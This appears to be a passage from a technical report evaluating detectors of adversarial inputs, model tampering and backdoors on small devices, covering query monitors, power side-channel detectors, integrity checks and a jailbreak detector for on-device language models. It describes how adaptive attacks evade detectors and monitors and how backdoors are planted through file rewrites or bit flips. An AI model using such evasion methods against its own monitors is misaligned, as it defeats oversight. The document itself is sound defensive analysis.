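| Activation distance, without the nudge | Averages and covariance matrix | No more model runs | For models with few activations |
| Activation distance, with the nudge | As above, plus stored results from every layer | Backward calculations and repeated runs | Unlikely |

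The main drawback of feature squeezing is the time it takes. With three filters, the model runs four times per picture, so a camera that runs 7.5 inferences a second would process fewer than two pictures a second. The chip also has to keep the original picture in memory while the model runs. A CIFAR-10 photograph takes 3 KB and fits easily, but a 224 by 224 pixel picture takes about 150 KB. The models in the earlier memory example need 215 KB or more, so the larger picture would not fit alongside them on a board with 340 KB.

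MagNet's autoencoders are tiny. The smaller of the two for digits has three layers and, by a count of its connections, 142 learned numbers, which take up 142 bytes at one byte each. The intermediate results need more memory, because each of the first two layers produces three numbers for every pixel. For a digit, that is about 2 KB per layer. For a frame the size of the Wyze model's input, one layer's output would fill nearly all of the memory on the 340 KB board.

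The covariance matrix for Lee and colleagues' detector grows with the square of the number of activations. The last layer of one of their networks has 512 activations, so its matrix has 262,144 entries and takes up about 1 MB at four bytes each. A small model with 64 activations would need only 16 KB, and the matrix never changes, so it can stay in flash memory. Nudging the input is harder to accommodate, because the chip has to calculate backwards through the network to find the direction of the nudge, and this requires intermediate results that a runtime normally discards. Leaving out the nudge may not matter much. In one test, with a model trained on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers as the abnormal inputs, the detection rate was 96.4 per cent with the nudge and 91.5 per cent without it, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

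A device maker may also lack access to the activations. Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, point out that suppliers often license a model as a compiled program that the buyer can run but not inspect. Such a buyer cannot use the activation-distance detector but can use the other two, which need only the model's answers. Paul and Zuzak object to MagNet and similar filters because of the computation, memory and delay they add. They are arguing for their own detector, which reads the chip's power use and is described later with the laboratory measurements.

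### When the attacker knows about the detector

The attacks in the tests above were designed only to change the model's answer. An attacker who knows about the detector can also try to keep the detector's score below its threshold, as in the last picture of the doorbell example.

An adaptive attack has to target the finished defence, according to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). If the designers then change the defence, the attacker has to be allowed to respond to the new version. The paper also recommends judging the defence on each picture by the attack that works best on that picture. For example, if a detector catches 80 per cent of the pictures from each of two attacks, but misses entirely different pictures each time, an attacker who can use either attack can get 40 per cent of the pictures through.

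*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, the 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner mentioned earlier, tested ten detectors from seven papers of the preceding year, all in the same way. Many failed even against attackers who didn't know about them, because their designers had tested them with weak attacks or easy pictures. All ten failed when the attacker also aimed to fool the detector. The detectors measured properties that their designers believed were inherent in adversarial examples, but pictures without those properties fooled the models just as well.

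MagNet's designers had anticipated some of this. When the attacker knew every detail of the defence, every altered picture got past the part of MagNet that rebuilds the input. Meng and Chen thought it very difficult to defend against such an attacker, so they proposed keeping part of the defence secret. They trained several different autoencoders and had the system choose one at random, so that an attacker could know the design but not the weights in use. In their test, accuracy on altered pictures rose from 0 to 80 per cent.

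Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested that secrecy in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They trained their own autoencoders to the published design, computed pictures that fooled all of them, and submitted these to a MagNet whose weights they had not used. The attack succeeded on 99 per cent of digits and 100 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs. The alterations had to be about 37 per cent larger for the digits and 50 per cent larger for the photographs than for an unprotected model, but they remained small. Giving every unit its own secret detector settings, the countermeasure considered in the previous section, may therefore not be enough.

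The evidence on feature squeezing is more disputed. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) describes adaptive attacks that used small alterations to defeat individual filters, the combined detector, and a combination of several other detectors. Combining weak detectors did not make attacks much harder, and pictures made to get past one detector often got past others too.

Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on their final version for digits, which had a much lower threshold than the version He and colleagues had attacked. The success rate fell from 100 to 68 per cent, and to 24 per cent when the attacker aimed for the least likely label. Many of the successful pictures were badly distorted. With a common limit on the size of the alteration, the success rate was 1 per cent or less. Xu and colleagues also made the rounding point of one filter random, which reduced the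 success rate from 68 to 17 per cent, but an attacker who prepared for several rounding points at once raised it to 47 per cent.

This defence of feature squeezing relies only on tests with images of digits. Xu and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on photographs, because they lacked a version of one filter that the attack software could handle. The attack's low success rate on digits depended on a detection threshold of 0.0029, which would flag nearly every photograph. The threshold for photographs is 1.21, which gives an attacker far more room to avoid detection. On CIFAR-10 photographs, He and colleagues attacked an earlier version that used two of the three filters, and their results were similar to those for digits.

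By 2020 it was normal for designers to try adaptive attacks on their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from the leading machine-learning conferences whose designers had tried such attacks, and circumvented them all. The designers' attacks had been incomplete, often in ways specific to one defence, and no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and have to be fitted to each defence by hand.

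A device maker who reads that a detector catches 98 per cent of attacks needs to know who carried out those attacks. Tests with standard attack software measure protection only against people who use that software and don't know about the detector. This protection may still be useful, since some attackers will fit that description. An adaptive test by the detector's own designers adds some assurance, but the experience of 2020 suggests that it adds less than a test by outsiders who want the detector to fail.

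### Detectors in 2025 and 2026, and hostile text

Recent work on small devices has focused more on resource use than on adaptive attackers. Tsiatsikas and colleagues include no on-device defence against adversarial examples in their review, but they report that Huckelberry and colleagues regard adversarial training as light enough for microcontrollers. In adversarial training, engineers add correctly labelled altered pictures to the training data. This training happens before release, so it needs no extra memory or time on the device, but it doesn't raise an alarm when an attack occurs.

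Combining adversarial training with a simple filter can protect a model better than either does alone. Xu and colleagues trained a digit-recognition model on alterations of up to a certain size and then attacked it with larger ones. Accuracy was 15 per cent with the training alone, 88 per cent with a filter alone and 94 per cent with both. The attacker again did not know about the filter, so the last two figures would probably be lower against one who did.

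Phones now also run language models. A jailbreak is a text prompt written to make such a model do something that its maker trained it to refuse. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) uses the Mahalanobis distance to detect jailbreaks. It fits a detector to the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, and the detector flags any prompt whose activations are too far from those. In the paper's experiments, the detector worked across several types of jailbreak. The distances for jailbreak prompts, including a new kind that the paper introduces, were well separated from those for ordinary prompts.

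The ordinary prompts in these experiments included plainly worded harmful requests. The detector therefore looks for signs of manipulation, and the model itself still has to refuse harmful requests that are plainly worded. On a phone, people mix languages, paste in code and misspell words. This unusual but innocent text could raise false alarms if the calibration prompts don't represent it well.

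On a phone, the detector could use activations that the language model computes anyway, so it might need little extra computation. But the paper does not establish that it works on the compressed models that phones run. Quantisation changes the activations, so a maker would have to measure the normal range again on the compressed model. Earlier image detectors also give reason for caution, because their designers reported clear separation between normal inputs and known attacks before adaptive attackers eliminated that separation. Penetration testers have also tried hostile text on a shipped product, Apple Intelligence, which is covered later with the other penetration tests.

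### Monitoring a series of queries

An attacker searching for an adversarial example usually fails many times first, and those failures can reveal the attack. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, feature squeezing flagged 20 to 25 per cent of unsuccessful attack pictures. If the results were independent, ten failures on CIFAR-10 would raise at least one alarm 92 per cent of the time. Ten harmless pictures would also do so 40 per cent of the time, so counting single alarms is not enough, and a query monitor instead looks for a pattern across the series of queries.

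Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, designed one for a model on a company's server, where an attacker can send pictures and see only the resulting labels. The attacker has to find out how small changes affect the label, and so sends long runs of nearly identical pictures. The monitor works as follows:

1. A small neural network, the encoder, converts each query into a short list of numbers, so that pictures that look alike get similar lists.
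2. The monitor stores these lists for each user.
3. For a new query, it finds the most similar earlier ones and computes their average distance from it.
4. If the average is below a threshold, the monitor reports an attack, and the company can close the account.

Comparing the pictures pixel by pixel would be simpler, but an attacker could evade this by slightly rotating or shifting each picture. Storing whole pictures would also take more space and put users' privacy at risk. The company may close the account after a random delay so that the attacker cannot tell which query revealed the attack.

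Chen and colleagues measured success by the number of accounts an attacker would use up before finding a working example. They found that the monitor easily detected the leading attacks of the time. They also devised an adaptive attack called query blinding, in which the attacker disguises each query but can still work out the answer to the original, and reported that the monitor withstood it. They acknowledged that the monitor cannot detect a search done offline or on a similar model, the weakness described in the previous section.

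Blacklight (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the encoder with hashes. It rounds the pixel values, computes hashes of many overlapping segments of the image and keeps a small selection of them. Nearly identical images share many of these hashes, and the monitor can check for matches quickly without running a second neural network.

PRADA, a monitor that Juuti, Szyller and colleagues published in 2019, is designed to detect model extraction. It measures how far each query is from the nearest earlier query with the same label. In ordinary use, these distances tend to follow a bell curve. Many extraction attacks use artificial queries that distort the curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when a statistical test finds the distortion. An attacker who sends only natural photographs may not distort the curve.

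Adaptive attacks have since weakened the case for monitors that look for similar queries. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) studied Blacklight and related designs. Their attacks use the monitor's reactions to learn which queries it treats as similar, then keep later queries just different enough to avoid detection. Success rates rose from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent on several image datasets, within a practical number of queries. The monitor's visible refusals helped the attacker, which suggests that the delayed or hidden response proposed by Chen and colleagues has some value.

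*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar, Feng and colleagues, 2023) analyses why monitors that look for similar queries are hard to tune. An attacker can evade a monitor that counts only very close queries as similar by making the queries less alike, but a monitor that accepts looser matches also flags harmless users who send related pictures. The paper derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of these monitors and supports them with experiments.

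*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) defends the general idea, arguing that research on attacks has unrealistically allowed attackers to bombard a model with queries that any monitor would notice. Its three detectors remembered only the last 50 queries, yet they caught most traditional attacks at the second query. These attacks were not designed to hide their pattern, so the result does not answer Feng and colleagues, but it does mean that even a monitor with such a short memory would force an attacker to use a more careful method.

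### What history a device can keep, and whom it can tell

A monitor needs little memory to store fifty queries if it keeps summaries. Fifty whole frames of the size used by the Wyze model would take about 17 MB, which would fit in a phone's memory but not a microcontroller's. If an encoder reduced each frame to 64 one-byte numbers, the history would take 3,200 bytes. The encoder would then use more of the device's resources than the history, since it is a second neural network that has to run on every input.

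This kind of monitor has a more basic problem with cameras. Chen and colleagues set their threshold so that it would flag 0.1 per cent of unrelated training pictures arriving in random order. A camera pointed at an empty porch produces thousands of nearly identical frames in a row, which the monitor treats as an attack. At ten frames a second, a history of 50 queries also covers only five seconds. The method is much better suited to a phone app in which people submit single photographs, although someone who photographs the same rash or plant ten times could still set it off.

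The history also has to persist when the device is switched off, so working memory alone is not enough. Flash memory solves this, but an owner with access to the circuit board may be able to erase that too. The stored summaries also become another record of what the camera or microphone has picked up.

A company that runs a monitor on a server can close an attacker's account, and opening a new one takes money or effort. A monitor on a device can exclude only the device's user. It can make the device refuse to answer, slow down or ask for a passcode, which makes sense when the attacker is a stranger trying to unlock someone else's phone. If the attacker owns the device, alerting the owner is useless, and the attacker can block reports to the maker by disconnecting the device from the network. The maker could require regular reports and treat missing ones as suspicious, but many honest owners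 also keep devices offline, some of them because the maker promised that their data would never leave the device.

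## Laboratory measurements of power use and hardware events as attack detectors

The four detectors below are side-channel monitors, which measure the current a chip draws, the radio waves it gives off, or how often certain events happen inside it. Side-channel monitors don't need a history of queries, and most designs don't need access to the model's weights or input. Most of these experiments use real chips, unlike the tests on picture collections above, but on laboratory boards rather than in products.

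### Why a calculation leaves a trace

A chip draws a tiny burst of current whenever one of its bits switches between 0 and 1. For example, a microcontroller might read the weight 37 (00100101 in binary) and then read the next weight into the same 8-bit store. If the next weight is 36 (00100100), one bit switches, but if an attacker has changed it to −38 (11011010), all eight bits switch and the chip briefly draws more current. An altered input has a similar effect because it changes the numbers that the model computes from it.

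Engineers usually measure the current with a shunt resistor, a small resistor in the chip's supply line. The voltage across it is proportional to the current, so with a 10-ohm resistor, one extra milliampere adds 10 millivolts. A converter records this voltage millions of times a second, producing a series of numbers called a power trace. The currents also create an electromagnetic field, which a probe can pick up without touching the circuit.

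Attackers first used such measurements to steal encryption keys. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) also covers their use in extracting machine-learning models. A defender can use the same measurements to check whether the model or its input has changed.

### Michscan and altered models

Paul and Zuzak (2025), in *Michscan*, describe a way to detect model tampering for someone who has licensed a compiled model and cannot read its weights. That person prepares a reference while the device is still in a trusted place, and repeats the measurement later:

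1. Choose one input at random and keep it. Run the untouched model on it 500 times and record a power trace each time.
2. Find the frequency at which the calculation stands out from the noise, and filter out all others. On the chip in the experiments this was 225 kHz.
3. Pick one filtered trace at random as the reference trace.
4. Calculate how closely each of the other 499 traces follows the reference trace. The measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for identical shapes and 0 for unrelated ones. These 499 values show how much the untouched model varies by itself.
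5. To check the device later, run the model on the same input five times and correlate each filtered trace with the reference trace.
6. Use a Mann-Whitney test to judge whether the five new values could come from the same population as the 499 old ones. If the resulting probability, the p-value, is below 0.00001, report tampering.

The Mann-Whitney test sorts all 504 values and uses only their ranks. The five new values should be scattered through the list if the model is unchanged, but gathered at the low end if someone has altered it. The test doesn't require the values to follow a bell curve, so it suits a signal that nobody fully understands.

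The filter matters because the traces are very noisy. In a preliminary test, single unfiltered traces from an untouched model and an altered one were indistinguishable by eye, and the difference became visible only in an average of 150 traces. With the filter, one trace from each model was enough to show the difference.

Paul and Zuzak tested Michscan on four models running on one microcontroller with an Arm Cortex-M4 processor. One model recognises spoken keywords, and the other three classify pictures. The researchers made 100 altered versions of each model in each of three ways: retraining the whole model to include a backdoor, retraining the final layer on wrong labels, and changing four weights in the final layer. With five traces per decision, Michscan flagged all 1,200 altered models and raised no false alarms in 400 cases with untouched models. In a further test, it detected 300 random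 changes to an early layer of the digit-recognition model, some as small as a single bit.

Paul and Zuzak recommend measuring only the final layer to save time and memory. They reason that tampering must affect that layer to change the answer. This is true for any input whose answer changes, but the check always uses the same input, which is unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger. An attacker might alter early weights so that the test input still produces the same numbers in the final layer, leaving that layer's trace looking normal. The 300 early changes were random, so they don't test this possibility.

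### How much five traces can show

If the model is unchanged, every way of ranking five new values among N reference values is equally likely. There are C(N+5, 5) ways, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The most extreme result, with all five new values at the bottom, therefore has this probability:

smallest one-sided p-value = 1 / C(N+5, 5)

With 23 reference values, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 98,280, slightly above the threshold of 0.00001. With 24 it is 1 in 118,755, so 24 is the minimum. Michscan's 499 reference values allow a p-value as low as 1 in 266 billion. In some places the paper gives the threshold as 0.00001 per cent, which is a hundred times stricter, but 63 reference values would be enough to meet it.

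The method requires an exact calculation of the p-value. Statistical software often uses a bell-curve approximation instead. For five values against 499, the approximation cannot give a one-sided p-value below about 0.00006, so a monitor that used it with the method's threshold would never raise an alarm.

The results with three traces per decision are harder to explain. The table gives the number of cases out of 100 in which Michscan reported tampering:

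| Model | Untouched | Backdoor | Final layer retrained | Four weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken keywords | 77 | 78 | 43 | 16 |
| Yes-or-no picture task | 48 | 61 | 52 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 54 | 84 | 77 | 15 |
| MNIST digits | 26 | 59 | 47 | 9 |

With three traces, Michscan flagged 205 of the 400 untouched models but only 67 of the 400 with four changed weights. Paul and Zuzak point out that the recommended minimum for the test is five traces. A small sample explains the missed attacks but not the false positives, because an exact Mann-Whitney test with this threshold should wrongly flag at most one untouched model in 100,000, whatever the number of traces. Perhaps the p-values for three traces were not exact, or the untouched models drew slightly different power during testing than when the reference was recorded. In the second case, however, five traces should have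 produced more false positives, and they produced none. The perfect score with five traces deserves some caution until someone repeats the experiment.

Even taken at face value, zero false positives in 400 decisions is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 0.75 per cent, by the rule of three. At that upper limit, a device that checked itself every hour would raise a false alarm every five or six days on average. That might be acceptable if the alarm only triggered a second check.

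### AdvScan and altered inputs

AdvScan, the 2026 detector mentioned earlier, uses the same kind of measurement to detect adversarial examples. An attacker may present an altered input only once, so AdvScan has to decide from a single trace. It also needs a separate reference for each label, because pictures of a 6 and a 0 produce different traces even when nobody has tampered with them.

To prepare the monitor, its user records about 100 power traces of harmless inputs for each label, filters them, picks one as the reference trace and correlates the rest with it. If the model later reads an altered 0 as a 6, the monitor compares that input's trace with those of genuine sixes. Paul and Zuzak tested this pair of digits and also recorded the activations in the model's final layer. The altered pictures could be distinguished from ordinary ones in both the activations and the power traces, which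 supports the researchers' explanation of why the method works.

The monitor flags an input if its correlation is too far from the average for that label. Paul and Zuzak call the calculation a one-sample t-test and give the usual formula:

t = (x̄ − μ₀) / (s / √n)

Here x̄ is the average of a sample of n values, s is their spread (the standard deviation) and μ₀ is the value to compare with the average. The formula would be the wrong test if applied literally, with 100 reference values as the sample and the new correlation as μ₀. It would test whether the new value equals the average, and with a threshold of 0.00001 it would flag about 64 per cent of harmless inputs. The reported results make sense only if the monitor divides by s alone, so that it flags values more than about 4.7 standard deviations from the average.

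The main experiment used two microcontrollers, three models and three families of attack. AdvScan missed 40 attacks among 318,400 inputs and raised no false alarms. Of the missed attacks, 24 were spoken commands.

Paul and Zuzak don't state how many of the inputs were harmless, but the totals fit exactly if they used 100 harmless inputs per label on each chip, and 100 altered inputs for every combination of attack type, true label and false label. If so, about 6,400 inputs were harmless and 312,000 were attacks. No false positives in 6,400 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.047 per cent. At that upper limit, a device that makes 10 inferences a second would raise about 400 false alarms a day.

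The design also allows some false alarms. At a threshold of 0.00001, one harmless input in 100,000 triggers an alarm, or about nine a day at this speed, if the correlations follow a bell curve. Paul and Zuzak checked this assumption with a standard test on 100 values per label. But the threshold is so far from the average that 100 values show almost nothing about how often harmless inputs reach it. A longer test would be easy to run. If a board ran for three days on varied harmless inputs, about 2.6 million inferences, without an alarm, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate would fall to one a day.

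Such a test would also have to include inputs that the model misreads without any attack. If a camera reports a statue as a person, the trace probably differs from the typical trace for a person, so AdvScan might flag it for the same reason it flags an altered 0. Ordinary mistakes like this would far outnumber attacks on a doorstep camera, but Paul and Zuzak give no separate results for them.

### What AdvScan costs in time and memory

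AdvScan can run on the same microcontroller as the model or on a second chip. On the same microcontroller, it needs 10 KB of working memory for a trace and increases the time to an answer from about 1 millisecond to 2.6 milliseconds. The paper gives only one inference time and does not name the model. The extra 1.6 milliseconds would be a smaller share of the total time with a larger model.

Running the monitor on a second chip leaves the first chip's memory free, but the trace has to be sent between them. Paul and Zuzak calculate a total delay of 13 milliseconds over a fast connection and 871 over a slow one. The device can either hold each answer until the monitor has approved it, or act at once and risk a late warning. A door lock would need to wait, while a camera that only sends alerts could act immediately.

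The monitor's filter selects a signal at 26.25 MHz. The external converter takes 105 million samples a second and can record this signal. The single-chip version uses the chip's own converter, which takes only about 5 million samples a second and can directly represent frequencies of up to about 2.6 MHz. It would therefore need a different filter or a special sampling technique, but the paper describes neither. The paper also doesn't specify which converter produced the accuracy figures. Michscan's filter selected 225 kHz for the same type of microcontroller and the same size of resistor, so anyone who builds such a monitor evidently has to find the right frequency for each measuring setup.

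### Electromagnetic traces and event counters

*EMShepherd* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2023) had earlier detected adversarial examples from electromagnetic traces. The model ran on an accelerator built from an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The researchers trained neural networks to recognise from a trace what kind of picture the model was processing, and added an anomaly detector for each label. If the model labels a picture "trousers" but the trace doesn't resemble those of trousers, EMShepherd rejects the picture. It never receives the picture itself, which helps protect privacy when the model processes medical scans or images from a bedroom camera.

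On Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, EMShepherd detected all five attacks with more than 90 per cent accuracy, and it caught every example from most types of attack. Ding and colleagues report a false-positive rate of less than 10 per cent, which they call acceptable. At 10 inferences a second, a rate of 10 per cent would mean 86,400 false alarms a day. The traces for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots resembled each other, so an attack that makes the model mistake one type of shoe for another presumably produces a smaller mismatch. In their comparison of detectors, Paul and Zuzak list a detection time of 169 milliseconds for EMShepherd. The Nest camera described earlier can start a new inference every 133 milliseconds, so EMShepherd would fall behind unless it processed several traces at once.

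Another approach is to count events inside the accelerator. In *Runtime Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Accelerators Using Performance Counters*, Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia (2025) propose SAMURAI. Its counters record quantities for each layer, such as the number of zeros and the average and largest activations. A small machine-learning model then classifies each set of readings as normal or hostile.

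The paper reports tests of three networks on three picture collections, with a headline accuracy of up to 97 per cent. The best of six classifiers reached 96 to 98 per cent, depending on the network and the collection. The test data paired every ordinary picture with an altered version, so an accuracy of 98 per cent would mean a false-positive rate of 2 per cent if the errors were evenly divided between ordinary and altered pictures. At 10 inferences a second, that would produce about 17,000 false alarms a day.

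Rahaman and colleagues put the extra time at 3.9 to 20.7 per cent of the total running time with the monitor included. Relative to the model's original running time, which is the usual comparison, their measurements give 4 to 26 per cent. The higher figures come from the deeper networks.

No chip seems to have these counters yet. The experiments obtained the metrics through hook functions, pieces of software that report what each layer computes, so the results indicate what such counters could detect but were not measured on a chip that has them. The paper leaves energy-efficient and compact counters to future work. Many processors already have general-purpose event counters, and Paul and Zuzak list a detector called AdvHunter that uses these, with an accuracy of 98.7 per cent. If that result held on a phone, its maker would not have to add a sensor.

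### Attackers who know about the monitor

Of the four detectors, only AdvScan has been tested against an attacker who adapts to it. The attacker knew AdvScan's alarm threshold and could read its p-values. He started with a strong alteration and weakened it until AdvScan no longer raised an alarm, then checked whether the model still misclassified the picture. Paul and Zuzak ran this test 500 times for each attack, starting from one digit and one photograph. In every run, the model classified the picture correctly by the time the alarms stopped.

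This attacker changes only the strength of a standard attack. He doesn't search for a picture that fools both the model and the monitor, as the adaptive attacks on earlier input detectors did. Trying such a search would require no knowledge of electronics. Since the power trace follows the activations in the final layer, the attacker could look for an altered 0 whose final-layer activations match those of a genuine 6. He would need the model's weights, but AdvScan's threat model includes an attacker who has them. The starting pictures are also too few to represent those an attacker could choose from.

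Ding and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack on EMShepherd would be extremely hard because the signal depends on the calculation in a complicated way, but they did not try one. Work on a related kind of monitor suggests that complexity alone is weak protection. In *Hiding in Plain Sight?* (2022), Han, Chan and colleagues studied monitors that use power traces to check whether a microcontroller is running its intended program. They wrote working malware that evaded these monitors across several detector models and hardware versions. Those monitors checked ordinary programs, so the result doesn't transfer directly to neural networks.

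SAMURAI's tests are narrower still, because Rahaman and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on a single attack, DeepFool. SAMURAI uses similar information to Lee and colleagues' activation detector, so it may also be weak against unfamiliar attacks.

Michscan's experiments do not include an attacker who tries to escape detection. Such an attacker might store the original model alongside the altered one and switch back to it whenever the test input arrives. This would take extra flash memory, and the check that recognises the test input would have to run outside the period the monitor records. Keeping the test input secret, or using several, would make this harder.

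### Updates, temperature and differences between chips

Every power reference applies to only one device and one version of the model. Paul and Zuzak state that Michscan's preparation must be repeated for each unit and after any change to the model, and AdvScan's on new hardware or after substantial changes. This is manageable in a factory, since 500 inferences take seconds or minutes. But when a device is updated over the internet, it is already in someone's home, and the new reference is only as trustworthy as the device. If an attacker has altered the model before the new reference is recorded, the detector will treat the altered version as normal.

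Temperature is a harder problem for Michscan's statistics. The p-value accounts for random variation between measurements, but five traces recorded within a second share the same temperature and supply voltage. If a camera in the sun is warmer than it was in the factory, and the heat lowers all five correlations slightly below the lowest of the 499 reference values, the test gives its most extreme p-value even though nobody has tampered with the model. Averaging more traces doesn't help, because the heat shifts them all in the same direction.

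Paul and Zuzak acknowledge the problem in both papers. They write that Michscan cannot tell tampering from a hardware fault or a change in the environment, and they call this a fundamental limitation. For AdvScan, they suggest repeating the preparation from time to time as the device ages. Neither paper reports measurements at different temperatures or over months of use. A maker could record references at several temperatures and use the one that matches the reading from the chip's built-in thermometer, though each extra reference adds factory time.

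The experiments also don't show how much two units of the same product differ. AdvScan worked on two types of chip, but each had its own reference. Nobody tested whether a reference from one unit works on another of the same type, as it would have to for a maker to avoid measuring every device. Some indirect evidence that signals can carry over comes from Meyers (2026), *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, which reports that his attacks on FPGA accelerators worked on different individual chips and under varying conditions. But an attacker who wants to reconstruct a picture can tolerate errors that a monitor with a threshold of one in 100,000 cannot.

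### Fitting the sensor in a product

Narimani, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring Power Side-Channel Challenges in Embedded Systems Security* that consumer circuit boards usually have no shunt resistor at the processor. Adding one requires altering the board. Measuring the main supply line instead also picks up noise from every other component. The resistor costs almost nothing, but it lowers the voltage that reaches the chip. At 30 milliamperes, the 10-ohm resistor in Paul and Zuzak's experiments would lower it by 0.3 volts. A phone processor draws far more current and would need a much smaller resistor, which gives a weaker signal.

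Narimani and colleagues also criticise the conditions under which researchers test power monitors. Many experiments use an isolated microcontroller with few or no other components running, whereas in a real product, peripherals and task-switching software add noise. Narimani's group considers it difficult and often impossible to apply results to a board of a different design, even one with the same processor. Michscan's threat model assumes that the device runs only the model, but a smart speaker has to maintain its wireless connection while it listens for its name.

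In both experiments, Paul and Zuzak also made the microcontroller send a signal at the start and end of each layer so that they could line up the traces exactly. A buyer who cannot change the compiled model cannot add these signals. Paul and Zuzak suggest finding the layer by its pattern in a longer trace, a technique known from attacks on encryption, but they did not test their detectors that way.

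Better signal processing may overcome some of these obstacles. Narimani and colleagues developed a method that separates signals by frequency and works on unmodified commercial devices, including one with a 1 GHz processor. They used it to detect intrusions and to identify which algorithms a device runs. Michscan's task of recognising four changed weights is harder than recognising a different algorithm, and it remains untested on such a device.

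A sensor inside the chip would remove the need for the resistor. Meyers used the reconfigurable circuits of an FPGA to measure small changes in supply voltage, and reports that such sensors can detect unusual inputs and hardware faults during inference with minimal overhead. Phones and cameras mostly use chips whose circuits cannot be changed after manufacture, so the sensor would have to be part of the chip's design.

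The device maker is best placed to add a sensor but often has less need for one. If it trained the model, it knows the weights and can check them directly. If it licensed a compiled model, it can still compute a hash of the file without knowing how the model works. A power measurement is useful when the chip's memory is locked against reading, or when an attacker changes the weights in working memory after the file has passed its check. A household cannot install a shunt resistor, and an owner who wants to attack the device can remove one. The most plausible users are makers of medical wearables or alarm systems, who can afford to measure each unit and whose customers want the device to resist attacks by strangers.

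A built-in sensor also creates a privacy risk, because its readings contain information about the input. Meyers reconstructed images and audio from the voltage fluctuations of accelerators. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes recovering prompts and answers from the electromagnetic traces of a small Llama model running on an edge device. That attack used a laboratory oscilloscope close to the chip. Malicious software with access to a built-in power sensor would not need an oscilloscope, although a slower sensor would reveal less. A manufacturer that sends traces to a server for analysis may in effect be sending recordings from the customer's home.

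Meyers also developed training methods that make a model's power use reveal less about its data. A model trained this way would probably give AdvScan or EMShepherd less information for detecting attacks.

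## Prototype tests of model-file and weight integrity checks

A device that can read its own model can compare it with the one the maker released, so it doesn't need to infer changes from power use. Whether this integrity check reveals an attack depends on when the device runs it, which files and memory it covers, and whether the attacker can interfere with the code that performs it.

### Attacks on files and on memory

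*DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who can read and replace the model in an app but has none of its training data. The attacker adds a branch to the compiled model, with a small neural network that looks for a trigger and a switch that replaces the model's answer when the network finds it. In one example, a trespasser carries a chosen trigger object past a smart camera, which works normally for everyone else.

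The paper tested the small network on photographs from 30 users. The network found 89.3 per cent of triggers when the trigger was an alert icon, but only 58.1 per cent when it was a handwritten sign. The paper's headline success rate of 93.5 per cent is the share of all photographs, with and without the icon, that the network sorted correctly. In five common models, the added branch took less than 2 milliseconds per inference and reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points, so a user would hardly notice it.

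The researchers then put altered models into 116 Android apps and repackaged the apps. Of these, 54 ran without crashing. In another 34, protection against repackaging, such as a check of the developer's signature, stopped the attack. This was the only effective protection that Li, Hua and colleagues found. The remaining 28 failed mostly because the researchers' tool could not handle the model's format or input. VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, reported no problem in any of the 54 apps that ran. The experiment did not include getting an altered app onto someone else's phone, which a real attack would also require.

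To rewrite weights with TYPHON, an attacker needs access to the model file but does not have to retrain the model. According to Huang and colleagues, the difficulty is finding the few weights that change the chosen behaviour without damaging the model's other behaviour. Their survey, whose lead author also developed TYPHON, gives no success rate for it. Related work suggests that rewriting the weights of released models is practical. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewrote weights for a harmless purpose, to add a hidden ownership mark to the models in Android apps, and succeeded with 81 per cent of 403 apps.

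Bit-flip attacks change the weights in working memory without changing the file, usually by a method called Rowhammer. In phones and computers, this memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge. Rowhammer accesses one row of memory cells so often that it can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse.

Earlier backdoors of this kind needed tens or hundreds of flips. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, report one that needs a single flip, in models with 32-bit floating-point weights. The flip changes a bit of the exponent, which can turn a weight of 0.75 into 1.5. The attacker then computes a trigger that strongly activates the altered weight. On average across four image datasets, inputs with the trigger produced the attacker's answer 99.6 per cent of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.06 per cent.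 *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a single-flip backdoor for quantised models, the type that small devices run.

These attacks require more access than the small number of flips suggests. Li, Meng and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the weights, has some ordinary inputs and can run a program on the same machine as the model. The attacks also depend on the memory chip. *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that many attack designs assume the attacker can flip any chosen bit, but each chip has its own pattern of weak cells. Hammering can also flip bits the attacker did not intend to change. A backdoor that works on one device may therefore fail on another unit of the same product, so buying a second unit helps this attacker less than it helps someone who prepares an adversarial pattern.

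### From the maker's signature to the loaded model

A home camera with a full set of integrity checks would use them in this order:

1. Before release, the maker computes a hash of the model file and signs it with a secret key.
2. When the camera starts, permanent code in the chip checks the signature of the next program, which checks the one after it, up to the program that runs the model. This is secure boot.
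3. That program hashes the model file as it loads it, and refuses to continue if the result differs from the signed hash.
4. From time to time, the maker's server asks the camera for an attestation of its software and model.
5. While the model is in use, the camera keeps checking the weights in memory.

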